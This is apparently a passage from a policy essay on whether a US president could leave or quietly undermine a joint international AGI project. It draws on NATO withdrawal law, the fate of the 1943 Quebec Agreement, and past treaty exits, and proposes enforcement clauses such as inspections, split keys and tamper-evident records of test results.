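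A whole chamber has a better chance. Congress could authorise a lawsuit in its own name, but that would need majorities in both houses, and apparently it has never done so. One house could act alone by passing a resolution. In the leading example, *House v. Mnuchin* (2020), the House had sued because the first Trump administration was spending more on a border wall than Congress had approved. The D.C. Circuit held that the House could sue, since the Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation and an appropriation needs the House's consent. The Supreme Court vacated the decision in 2021, after President Biden stopped the construction, so judges may find its reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

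Section 1250A bans spending on an unapproved exit from NATO, so either house could make a similar argument there. But courts seem to require an injury to one of Congress's constitutional powers. Breaking a statute may not qualify, even though the participants at Brookings thought the statutory violation was the strongest argument on the merits. One of them suggested arguing that the ban changes how much power the Constitution leaves to the president, so a suit to enforce it also protects a constitutional limit.

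Bradley doubts that courts would let Congress sue, because courts have become strict about such cases. *The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law* (2026), published by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), is more optimistic and expects Congress to go to court. At least one house would have to be willing to sue. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, so from January 2027 either could plausibly authorise a suit against Trump.

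If a court did reach the merits, Congress would have some evidence that OLC's opinions leave out. According to Brookings, one participant found that a State Department list of treaties that presidents ended alone consists largely of old naturalisation treaties, which the government ended in consultation with a Senate committee after court rulings had made them unenforceable. The Biden administration also debated whether to challenge Section 1250A as unconstitutional and decided not to, which lawyers for Congress could present as acceptance. The participants mostly favoured Congress on the law, but one of them still called litigation a long shot.

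### The time between notice and exit

A court can dismiss a case as unripe if it is filed too early, or as moot if a ruling would no longer make a difference. The participants at Brookings thought the safest time to sue over a NATO withdrawal was during the year between the president's notice and the exit. They doubted a president would give the additional 180 days' warning that Section 1250A requires, since Trump ignored a similar rule when he left the Open Skies Treaty.

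A year leaves little time for a lawsuit. In *Goldwater*, the Supreme Court issued its order less than three weeks before the Taiwan treaty expired. A NATO case could move faster because nobody would seriously dispute the facts, so a judge could skip most preliminaries and rule on the law. But the administration now often takes its losses straight to the Supreme Court's emergency docket, where the justices can act on short written arguments. The plaintiffs might therefore get only one chance to present their full case. They would need to make it seem urgent enough for a judge to take seriously, but not so urgent that the justices decided it in a hurry.

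PISM thinks an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, would work only if it came before the notice. After that, the one-year notice period would run regardless of what an American judge ordered. Some participants at Brookings argued that an unlawful notice does not start that period. Allies would be unwise to count on this, because treaty partners ordinarily cannot examine whether another country's notice followed its own law, as Rademaker (2021) points out in *Are There Shortcuts for the U.S. to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty?* The government could still revoke a notice before it took effect, but a judge might hesitate to order a secretary of state to send a diplomatic message.

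### What a court could order

Judges are very reluctant to give orders to a president. A dispute over whether they may do so could alone reach the Supreme Court and use up the time available. The participants at Brookings therefore looked for another defendant. The United States is the depositary of the North Atlantic Treaty, which means it receives notices and keeps the list of members. State Department officials do this work, so a plaintiff could sue them instead. PISM notes that the likely defendant in 2026 would be Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who co-sponsored the law at issue.

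The participants preferred a declaration to an injunction. A court would declare that the notice was legally insufficient and that the United States was still a member. This would avoid a fight over whether a court can command the president, and give allies and future administrations something to rely on. But a declaration does not order anyone to act, so officials who ignored it would not be in contempt of court unless a judge followed it with an order.

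An injunction against leaving NATO would have limited value anyway. The treaty requires very little of the United States, and a president could obey the court while leaving NATO posts empty and blocking decisions. An AGI agreement or statute that banned specific acts, such as moving the weights, would give a judge something more definite to forbid.

### What allies could do with a favourable ruling

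Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a country that joined a treaty in violation of its own law can use the violation to invalidate its consent only if the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. The article is about joining, so applying it to an exit would take an argument by analogy. The test would also be very hard to meet, because other governments could hardly call a violation of the ban obvious as long as OLC claims that Congress cannot forbid exit. A US court judgment against the exit would change that, and the participants at Brookings thought it would make the Article 46 case about as strong as it could be.

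The World Health Organization has taken a similar position without a court judgment. According to Brookings, it maintains that the United States has not validly left, because the American statute on membership makes exit conditional on paying outstanding dues. The founders of an AGI project could likewise make exit conditional on something as easy for anyone to verify as payment, such as a certificate from joint inspectors that all the weights were still in the agreed facilities.

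With a ruling in their favour or an unmet condition, the allies could go on treating the United States as a member that was breaking its promises. They could keep its deposits and refuse to divide up the project's property, and companies in their countries would have a firmer basis for refusing to deal with the American side. There is a precedent in the United Nations, which overlooked Indonesia's absence after it announced in 1965 that it was leaving, and let it resume its seat in 1966 without applying again. But that worked because Indonesia wanted to return. The World Health Organization's position has not made the Trump administration take part, and a ruling would not by itself bring back a copied model.

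### Whether a later president could rejoin

If the exit did take effect, the law professor Jean Galbraith argues that a later president could rejoin the treaty without another two-thirds vote of the Senate. She reasons in *Rejoining Treaties* (2020) that Senate resolutions of consent usually have no expiry date, and that presidents have ratified treaties years after receiving consent. A president who leaves a treaty ends the country's membership but cannot erase the Senate's resolution. The consent would lapse only if its own wording, a later two-thirds vote of the Senate or a later Act of Congress cancelled it.

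The best precedent for a president who wants to rejoin is UNESCO. Ronald Reagan withdrew the US, and Bradley's research shows that George W. Bush rejoined in 2003, apparently relying on the statute that had authorised the original entry. That precedent covers agreements that Congress authorised by statute, but no president has yet rejoined an Article II treaty in this way.

Rademaker replies that the Senate's consent lets a president ratify a treaty only once, and that nobody had previously thought otherwise. If consent lasted forever, he argues, a president could revive the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan and commit the country to a possible war with China. He adds that the Senate confirms officials in similar words, so by the same logic a president might reappoint a former defence secretary without a new vote. Supporters of the theory answer that Congress implicitly cancelled its consent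 to the Taiwan treaty when it passed the Taiwan Relations Act. Rademaker objects that this would let the president decide which old consents Congress had implicitly cancelled.

In *The President's Authority to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty*, Galbraith (2021) applied her argument to that treaty, but Biden did not rejoin it. The UN climate convention may be the next test. Nevitt and Patel think a future president could almost certainly rely on the Senate's 1992 vote to rejoin, while CEI, a free-market advocacy group, insists on a new vote in *Trump withdraws from UN Framework Convention; ends illusion we'll always have Paris*. A court might refuse to decide this question too, and then the president would probably get to rejoin.

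If the first exit was illegal, a new president might do better to deny that it was valid than to promise to "rejoin", which participants at Brookings warned could imply that it was. One participant suggested that the new administration have OLC issue an opinion rejecting the exit, and that the president sign an executive order on the first day in office.

For an AGI project, the Senate or Congress could avoid much of this dispute by stating in its original approval that a president may rejoin without a new vote. The allies would also have to agree to the US rejoining. After a president had used the AGI alone for two years, the allies might want much stricter terms or have built their own systems.

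### Who could sue over a joint AGI project

The project's founders could write terms that give particular Americans something to lose if the president left. These terms would be most useful if the agreement were self-executing or Congress had made it part of US law, because plaintiffs must also show that the president broke a law.

| Term | Who could sue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares to private American investors | Shareholders | Courts usually expect a company, not its shareholders, to sue over harm to the company |
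| Direct contracts with US firms, universities and cities | Contract holders | Firms that depend on federal contracts may be afraid to sue |
| Staff posts reserved for citizens of member countries | American employees | The project could remove the injury by letting them stay |

Each weakness has a partial remedy. Shares could carry rights of their own, such as a fixed payment from the project's US income that would stop if the United States left. Suppliers should contract with the project itself, since one paid through the Pentagon might lose nothing when the United States withdrew. Including small suppliers and local governments, such as a Virginia town that sells water to the data centre, would also help. The agreement could automatically end American employees' posts on the day of withdrawal. That would be hard on the employees, but it would guarantee that somebody could go to court.

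Judges also generally refuse an injunction when money would repair the harm, and a supplier's lost income is easy to compensate, so the president could pay the supplier and keep the AGI. An employee or a member of the project's staff council whose legal duty was to approve the release of the weights might have a better claim to an injunction, because money would not restore that role. A suit by one house of Congress over unlawful spending would have the same advantage.

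### Secrecy

All of this assumes that people know what the president has done. A notice to leave NATO would be public within hours, but an AGI agreement might be classified, and so might the decision to break it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a law on secret surveillance. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because they could not prove that the government was listening to them. A shareholder who only suspected that officials had copied the weights could fail for the same reason.

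The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, and judges have dismissed whole cases when too little evidence remained. Even if a case survived, the parties might spend months arguing over what had happened, so the plaintiffs would lose the speed that makes a NATO case manageable.

Presidents do not always publish international agreements when the law requires it. A 2022 law requires the State Department to post nearly all international agreements on its website within 120 days after they take effect. In March 2026 the publisher Lawfare sued the department for leaving out agreements on deportations, arms sales and a minerals fund with Ukraine. Lawfare's lawyers at CREW, a group that campaigns for government ethics, report that on 31 August the court refused to dismiss most of the case and agreed that the department was probably breaking the law. The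 ruling came almost six months after Lawfare sued, and the case was only about whether the public could read the agreements.

The founders could keep technical details secret but publish the voting rules, the ban on moving the weights and every notice of withdrawal. Congress could also appoint security-cleared lawyers in advance to argue the allies' side before a judge in private.

### Whether a court could act in time

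Copying a model takes far less time than suing over it. If the weights took up 10 terabytes, a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second could copy them in a little over two hours. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within a day, but only after someone has discovered the problem and filed a case. David Victor, a professor of public policy, told Inside Climate News that the Trump administration acts without waiting to learn how a court will rule.

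The owners' quick victory in the steel mills case offers less reassurance here because Truman could return a mill intact, whereas a government that returned a set of weights could keep a copy. Inspectors would struggle to prove that it had not. If nobody could undo the transfer, a judge might dismiss the case as moot. PISM lists what Congress could do if the courts declined to act, including cutting off money, blocking nominations and impeaching the president, but all of these would take weeks or months.

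A court would have a much better chance of stopping the president if the weights could not be used during the case. If a split key still protected the model, the allies could withhold their parts of the key until a court had ruled, and a year's notice might then be long enough for a lawsuit. If the model was already running on chips in Virginia, a judge would have to forbid copying before the president ordered it.

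## Would a president need to leave at all? The Quebec Agreement and non-performance

If a president never sends a withdrawal letter, a court has even less to review. The United States could stay in a joint AGI project, keep its votes and stop doing what the agreement requires. This non-performance is harder to prove than an exit because the government can deny it.

The closest precedent is the Quebec Agreement, the wartime agreement under which the United States and Britain built the atomic bomb. It gave Britain a veto over the use of a decisive new weapon. No president ever gave notice of leaving the agreement, but within five years Britain had lost the veto and most of the cooperation it had expected.

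### What Roosevelt and Churchill agreed

Britain was initially ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. Historian Andrew Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* reports that British scientists had set out the steps for building a uranium bomb by July 1941, and that their government showed no enthusiasm when Roosevelt proposed a joint project. A year later the American programme had grown into the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned that the early British research was "a dwindling asset". By then the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists join them.

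Roosevelt and Churchill ended the standoff at Quebec on 19 August 1943. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, they promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it "against third parties without each other's consent". A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would plan the work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant.

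Under the agreement, scientists working on the same research would share their findings fully, but the two countries would share information about the design and operation of large plants only as the committee approved case by case. Britain also let the US president decide the terms on which Britain would benefit from any post-war commercial use. The agreement had no end date, exit clause or penalty.

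In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a further memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. They agreed that full collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". On paper this bound the United States more tightly than most treaties do, because neither country could end the collaboration alone.

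According to Brown, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the memorandum. After he died in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated copy, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for one. Churchill sent a photograph of the document with a covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

### The one time Britain used its vote

On 30 April 1945 the senior British officer on the committee, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, told London that the Americans would soon need its views on using the bomb. Churchill initialled his approval on 1 July. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) show that Wilson delivered Britain's consent at the Pentagon three days later. The consent covered any number of atomic attacks on Japan.

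Historians disagree about how much this consent mattered. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes an orthodox view, held by two British official historians, that London knew its opinion was irrelevant and approved whatever Washington wanted. Other historians think Churchill had his own reasons to agree, because he wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union after the war.

Hymans criticizes both views for treating Britain as if it had a single opinion. Three of the few officials who knew about the bomb had reservations about using it without more diplomatic preparation. One of them, the ambassador Lord Halifax, went to Stimson on his own initiative to suggest giving the Japanese 48 hours' warning. But Churchill had kept the project secret from most of the cabinet and the military chiefs, so these doubts never became a British position. Clement Attlee, who replaced him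 as prime minister days before the bombing of Hiroshima, recalled knowing "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

Since Britain agreed, nobody knows whether a refusal would have stopped Truman. The Americans did at least ask, although Britain had no physical means of preventing them from using the bombs. The episode also suggests that an allied vote is a weak check if one leader casts it in secret. A joint AGI project could require each founding member to consult a group of security-cleared ministers and legislators before voting on a major decision.

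### How the cooperation stopped

In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. The committee began drafting a replacement for the Quebec Agreement. By early 1946, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, a draft required only "prior consultation" with the British instead of their consent.

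The American members then pointed out that Article 102 of the United Nations Charter might require the governments to register a new agreement, according to R. Gordon Arneson's later State Department summary, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Publishing it could have upset the UN's talks on international control of atomic energy. In April 1946 Britain proposed to avoid this by recording the terms in the committee's minutes. The Americans answered that minutes would still change the basis of cooperation, so the governments would have to report them too.

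Less than two years later, the United States replaced the Quebec Agreement through an agreed minute of the same committee. By then the UN talks were deadlocked, so publicity would have done less harm. But the Charter had not changed, so the legal objection in 1946 was probably more a reason for delay than a real obstacle.

The underlying dispute was over plutonium. Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to produce it and wanted American designs. Truman told Attlee that he had understood "full and effective cooperation" to cover only basic scientific information. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less on matters that would benefit Britain. He asked Mackenzie King to support his interpretation, but State Department papers show that King avoided giving his own.

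Truman's position had some basis, because the Quebec Agreement left information about plants to case-by-case approval. That loose wording allowed him to withhold what Britain most needed without clearly violating the text. His position is much harder to reconcile with the Hyde Park memorandum.

Congress then turned this reluctance into law. Senator Brien McMahon's bill to put atomic energy under civilian control originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and legislators renamed the bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information". Truman signed the McMahon Act, officially the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, that August. Its controls covered civilian as well as military information, and disclosure could carry the death penalty.

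Congress passed the Act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. It did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Churchill told the House of Commons that he showed McMahon the document in January 1952, more than five years after the Act became law (Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, 1954).

The breakdown began before the Act, and British members of the committee were already complaining in April 1946 that cooperation was neither full nor effective. But the Act made the breakdown much harder to reverse. After 1946, a president who changed his mind needed Congress to resume cooperation, which he could previously have done under the wartime agreements. Dwight Eisenhower considered the restrictions on allies unreasonable when he became president, but Britain didn't get a lasting agreement on nuclear cooperation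 until 1958.

### How Britain lost its veto

In 1947 Truman's officials had to tell the new congressional committee on atomic energy about two wartime concessions. The United States needed British consent to use the bomb, and Britain was receiving half the uranium from the Belgian Congo while the American programme was short of it.

*Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* describes a meeting that November with Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper. Robert Lovett, the second-ranking official at the State Department, explained that Britain had wanted the veto partly because an enemy might retaliate against Britain if the Americans used the bomb in Europe, but he planned to scrap the clause. Vandenberg approved of Lovett's aims, but warned that if the talks failed he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term American aid to Britain.

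The threat was serious because Britain's economy had collapsed after the United States ended its wartime aid, and Congress was about to debate the Marshall Plan to rebuild Europe. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) show that Lovett brought the talks forward to keep the atomic dispute out of that debate.

Britain's main bargaining asset was uranium. Since July 1946 it had split new ore equally with the United States, and it had accumulated about 3,200 tons, far more than it could use. *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948) reports that the British negotiators arrived with instructions not to give up any of it. Halfway through the talks they went home to consult, and they returned ready to ship most of it abroad.

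The governments recorded the result on 7 January 1948 in a *modus vivendi*, an informal interim arrangement. Lovett's lawyers had advised him that it did not need Senate approval.

| What the United States gained | What Britain gained |
|---|---|
| Freedom to use the bomb without British consent | An end to the president's power to set the terms of its commercial benefits |
| All of the Congo's uranium for two years, plus 250 tons already on its way to Britain | Enough uranium for its current operations |
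| British stocks above a minimum working level | Information in nine agreed fields, as far as American law allowed |

The information was worth less than it might seem, because the United States would share it only if doing so promoted American security. Lovett told Congress that the terms were "heavily loaded in our favor". The United States later shared less than Britain wanted. In February 1950 the British physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, was exposed as a Soviet spy, and the small remaining chance of a joint programme disappeared.

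Britain did better by building its own bomb. A few ministers secretly decided to build it in January 1947, after Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin argued that the country could not accept an American monopoly. The bomb was not ready until October 1952. Kenneth Younger, a junior minister, told Parliament that sending British scientists to North America during the war had held back production at home (Hansard (1951)). An ally that gave up its own AI programme to join an AGI project could face a similar delay just when it needed an alternative.

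Attlee tried to recover some influence in December 1950, after Truman's remarks about the bomb and the Korean War alarmed him. Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*, reports that Truman promised not to consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, Truman refused, saying that writing down a man's word did not make it any better.

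By the next day his advisers had replaced the promise with a public statement that he wished to keep the prime minister informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British kept it in their own files but removed it from the copy they gave Washington.

### What caused the promises to fail

Britain lost its veto mostly because the balance of power had shifted. In 1943 the United States wanted British scientists and British help in buying uranium. After the war it had the bombs, the plants and the knowledge to run them, while Britain needed American money. Britain held nothing that the bombs needed to work, but it did hold uranium, and the equal division of ore lasted until Washington bargained for a change. Supplying chips or holding part of a split key could likewise give allies in an AGI project more influence than a right to object.

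Custody also mattered inside the United States. The McMahon Act put atomic weapons in the hands of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so the armed forces could not use them unless they were handed over. The armed forces repeatedly asked Truman for the weapons, but he never let them have more than nine complete ones. This gave him practical control over the military before there was any formal policy on who could order an attack.

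Secrecy did more damage to the promise to share information than to the veto. If Congress had known about the wartime agreements in 1946, it might have made an exception for Britain. It is less clear that openness would have saved the veto, since the senators who learned of it wanted to abolish it, though they might have accepted it in 1943, when British help still seemed necessary.

Secrecy also made it harder for Britain to complain. Churchill called the Quebec Agreement "solemn, formal, and official", but acknowledged that it had been too secret for either country to ratify (Hansard). Even his War Cabinet had not known the details. When a member of Parliament protested in 1951 that Britain had lost its right to be consulted, both governments were still refusing to publish the text.

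The agreement's legal form probably mattered less than its secrecy. An Article II treaty would have involved the Senate, but a later Act of Congress could still have overridden it, and Truman could still have read it narrowly. The informality mainly made the veto easier to remove, because a committee minute could end what two leaders had agreed in private.

Congress was as responsible as the president for the broken promises. It cut off the information in 1946 and pressed to end the veto in 1947. State Department records show that in 1949 members of Congress tried to stop the executive branch from sharing more without formal congressional action. In a joint AGI project, Congress might ban foreigners from seeing advanced models after a spying scandal in a member country, even if the president wanted to honour the agreement.

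The Act that founded the project could guard against an accidental ban by stating that no later secrecy law applies to the project unless that law names it. A later Congress could still cut off the allies, but it would have to do so knowingly.

### Non-performance in NATO

At the Brookings meeting on NATO in July 2026, one participant said that allied governments worried less about a formal American exit than about the United States making the alliance unworkable from inside. According to the participant, they feared that Washington might withhold important appointments, block exercises and decisions, or even prevent a European response to a Russian attack.

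NATO is vulnerable to non-performance because its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision by withholding agreement. An American officer has always held NATO's top military command in Europe. A president could weaken that command by leaving the post empty and could call the vacancy an ordinary delay.

The defence pledge is also flexible. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, each member must help an ally under attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary". A president could send supplies instead of troops and say that the United States had kept its word.

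Doubt about the US commitment to an alliance can damage it before any attack. Arab News' *Can Trump pull the US out of NATO?* (2026), a Reuters report from April, describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declined to reaffirm the commitment to collective defence hours before Trump again threatened to leave. Max Bergmann, a former State Department official, told Reuters that Congress could do little if the president and the military were not committed to the alliance. Section 1250A forbids suspending the treaty without authorisation, but a judge would struggle to treat an evasive answer to a reporter as a suspension.

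A joint AGI project would be easier to police than NATO in one respect. NATO's most important promise concerns a war that may never happen, so nobody can test it in advance. A joint AGI project would involve daily duties, such as admitting inspectors and sharing test results, so the allies could see within days whether the United States was performing them.

### Clauses against non-performance in an AGI project

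The Quebec Agreement left disputes to a committee that the two governments controlled. When the governments disagreed in 1946, the committee could only send the matter back to them. MacAskill's plan has a similar weakness, because the allies could not outvote the United States on enforcement. Penalties would therefore have to follow automatically once inspectors certified certain facts.

| What a president might do | What would expose it | What would follow without a vote |
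|---|---|---|
| Withhold access from allied staff | Entry logs, and reports due on fixed dates | New training runs stop, and allies suspend chip and equipment deliveries |
| Run a parallel secret programme | A register of advanced chips, and inspections of large data centres, including military ones | The country loses the use of the project's models and its share of the profits |
| Classify results so that allies cannot see them | A record of every training run and test, with a copy in each founder's hands | Nobody may use the model or build on it |
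| Stall votes or leave seats empty | Published deadlines for meetings, appointments and decisions | Deputies take the empty seats, and the existing inspectors and budget continue |

A president can use a general promise to withhold access, as Truman did by reading "full and effective cooperation" narrowly. An AGI agreement should therefore list whom each ally's experts may question and what each ally may see, such as training logs, safety test results and records of who has used the model. A missing report should count as a violation whatever the excuse, so that inspectors do not have to prove bad intentions.

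Some delays would be innocent, so the agreement might allow three days to correct a problem. A president could abuse this by locking allied staff out for two days every week, or 104 days a year. The agreement should also limit the total, for example to ten days a year.

A secret parallel programme would be the hardest violation to find. Inspectors could compare chip sales with the chips they count in declared data centres. If companies had delivered a million advanced chips to the United States and inspectors could find only 900,000, the government would have to account for the rest. Unexplained electricity use or the sudden departure of many of the project's engineers would also be clues. American law would also have to protect engineers who reported secret work to the project's inspectors.

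If a president refuses to admit inspectors to a military site, the refusal should itself trigger a penalty. Otherwise, secrecy would become the easiest defence against a charge of non-performance. The same rules must apply to the allies, since Britain responded to American non-performance in the 1940s by starting its own secret weapons programme.

An AGI treaty would also have to cover later inventions. In 1954 Churchill said he would have considered the Quebec Agreement to cover the hydrogen bomb if it had still been in force, although the text dealt with the atomic bomb (Hansard). An American president could have disagreed. The treaty should expressly include any successor that the project's models, data or staff help create, so that a president could not avoid the allies' votes by giving a new system another name.

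A government might have good reasons to classify some findings, such as a method for making a biological weapon. But if American officials alone decided what to classify, they could hide almost anything, including evidence that the model was loyal to the president. The founders could make classification a joint decision and guarantee a few cleared experts from each country access to classified results. Congress would have to authorise this in advance, or American engineers might commit a crime by answering an ally's questions.

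Each founder could also receive a cryptographic fingerprint of every test result, a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone altered it. The code would not reveal the result, but the allies would know that the result existed and could later check that they had received the original. This would work only if the project's computers created the fingerprints automatically, since officials could otherwise leave out an embarrassing test.

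**Stalled votes.** When the Combined Policy Committee met on 10 December 1947, it had not met for ten months. An AGI project could change greatly in that time. Its governing committee should meet on fixed dates whether or not the Americans attend, and each country should name deputies in advance.

The rule for a missed vote matters as much as the deadline. If a missed vote counted as approval, a president could get a model released by preventing a meeting. If it ended the inspectors' appointments, the president could remove them the same way. A missed vote should therefore leave existing safeguards in place and keep any new model locked.

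All these penalties depend on the allies having something to withhold. Britain had uranium, but the Quebec Agreement did not make its delivery conditional on Britain receiving information, which is close to what Attlee complained about in 1946. The founders of an AGI project could include such a condition by having the Netherlands release each shipment of chipmaking equipment only after inspectors certified that all the allies had received the previous month's reports.

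A president could respond as Vandenberg did, by threatening something the ally needed even more. That would be harder if the treaty obliged Japan, Germany and South Korea to suspend their deliveries at the same time. Dutch ministers could then tell Washington that they had no discretion to release the equipment, though Washington could still press them to break the treaty.

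## Has the price of leaving deterred presidents?

Penalties for leaving would protect a joint AGI project only if presidents care about them. Presidents have left some agreements over the objections of close allies, but they have also threatened to leave others and stayed. Most of the recent cases involve Donald Trump, so they are weaker evidence about other presidents.

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, according to the Arms Control Association (2019), which campaigns for such treaties.

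In 2014 the United States concluded that Russia had broken the INF Treaty by developing a new cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019) shows that Congress supported diplomacy but also prepared for the treaty to end. Congress told the Pentagon to study military responses, and its defence act for 2018 required work on a new American ground-launched cruise missile while the United States was still a party to the treaty.

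On 20 October 2018, Trump said the United States would leave the treaty. He cited the Russian missile and China, which the treaty did not bind. The announcement surprised allies in Europe and Asia. Germany's foreign minister asked Washington to consider the consequences for Europe, and Japanese officials called withdrawal "undesirable".

The administration had planned to give notice on 4 December. German Chancellor Angela Merkel and other European leaders asked for time to persuade Russia to comply, and Washington waited another 60 days. In January Russia offered to put the missile on display. American officials rejected the offer because an inspection could not confirm the missile's range.

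On 2 February 2019 the United States, citing Russia's material breach, immediately suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and gave the six months' notice required to withdraw. Russia then suspended its own participation. The treaty allowed a country to withdraw only if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, but *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) notes that the departing country could decide for itself whether they had.

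By then the allies had changed their public position. Trump claimed NATO's full support in his administration's *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019). When the exit took effect on 2 August, NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) confirmed that support and held Russia solely responsible for the treaty's end. In private the allies were probably less united. Some had doubted the American evidence, and Merkel complained in February that the United States and Russia had cancelled a treaty designed for Europe "and we are left sitting there."

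Leaving cost the United States little at first. The Pentagon requested nearly $100 million to develop three missile systems that the treaty would have banned, a tiny part of its budget. European countries faced more of the risk, because Russian missiles could reach them and Russia threatened to target any country that hosted new American ones. Some members of Congress criticised the decision to leave and proposed limits on producing and deploying the new missiles, but Congress did not forbid leaving.

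This was an unusually easy treaty to leave. The United States had a serious complaint, lost no trade and had no need of Russia's goodwill. The allies' objections led to a 60-day delay but did not change the decision. The case also suggests that allies who depend on American protection may publicly endorse an exit they had hoped to prevent. A president who wanted to leave a joint AGI project could look for a similar complaint. It would be hard to accuse the Netherlands of threatening American survival, but much easier to accuse China if China had joined as a non-founding member.

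### Exits that allies opposed

Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016 without a Senate vote. Each member sets its own target for emissions and faces no penalty for missing it. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave. France, Germany and Italy responded jointly that the agreement could not be renegotiated, but they could not make him stay. Leaving did the American government almost no direct harm, and the harm from any extra warming would be spread across the whole world and over decades.

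The Paris Agreement did slow Trump down. No member could give notice until three years after it took effect, and leaving then took another year. The United States therefore did not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. Joe Biden won, and the United States rejoined 107 days after leaving. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the three-year restriction had expired, so the second exit took effect a year later, with three years of his term remaining.

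In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal had no exit procedure because it was a political commitment. Trump left it in May 2018 by restoring American sanctions, which took full effect that November.

Britain, France and Germany had helped negotiate the deal and tried to save it. The European Union barred European companies from complying with the restored sanctions, and the three governments set up a company to handle payments for trade with Iran. Most large European companies left Iran anyway, because they needed American customers and banks more than Iranian ones. The allies objected strongly, but their own companies lost business.

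The United States did lose a legal right when it left the Iran nuclear deal. In 2020 it tried to use the deal's procedure for restoring United Nations sanctions on Iran, arguing that it still counted as a participant, but thirteen of the other fourteen members of the Security Council opposed this. Allies in an AGI project could likewise refuse to recognise any rights that a president still claimed after leaving the project.

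Other harms came much later. Iran began exceeding the deal's nuclear limits in 2019, and in 2026 the United States and Israel fought a war against it. Nobody can know whether the deal would have prevented that war. But a president deciding whether to leave an agreement may give little weight to harms that could come eight years later and have several causes.

On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international agreements and bodies, nearly half of them connected to the United Nations. They included the UN climate convention, which underlies the Paris Agreement, and the panel of scientists that reviews climate research for governments. The United States would no longer pay contributions to these bodies or vote in them. The European Union's climate commissioner called the exit from the convention regrettable, but this criticism carried no penalty for the United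 States.

### Agreements that Trump threatened to leave and kept

In April 2017 Trump came close to giving notice that the United States would leave NAFTA. The leaders of Canada and Mexico called him, and American farmers and businesses warned about the markets they would lose. The Mexican and Canadian currencies fell on the news. He decided to renegotiate instead. Leaving would have quickly hurt Americans who could identify the cause, many of them in states that had voted for him.

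In October 2018, the Trump administration gave a year's notice that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. It objected to rates that let Chinese sellers send small parcels to the United States cheaply. The following September, weeks before the withdrawal would have taken effect, the members agreed to let the United States set its own rates, and the administration withdrew the notice. Leaving would have disrupted mail for American businesses and for citizens voting from abroad. But the other members gave the United States most of what it wanted, so avoiding that disruption was probably only part of the reason it stayed.

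### The threats to leave NATO in 2026

Trump's demand for Greenland strained NATO early in 2026. The war with Iran then caused an open break. Trump wanted the allies to help in the war and in reopening the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route for much of the world's oil, and they refused.

On 1 April *The Telegraph* published an interview in which Trump called NATO a "paper tiger" and American membership "beyond reconsideration" (Semafor's *Trump threatens to pull US out of NATO* (2026)). *Trump threatens NATO exit, scaling up tensions with allies* (Irish and Tabahriti, 2026) reported the same day that he was considering withdrawal. Many people expected him to announce a withdrawal in his address to the nation that evening, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary* (2026), but he did not.

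Trump met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, the next week. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, told reporters beforehand that Trump had discussed leaving NATO and would probably raise it with Rutte. Euronews (2026) reported that CNN asked Rutte several times after the meeting whether Trump had said the US would leave, and that Rutte avoided a direct answer.

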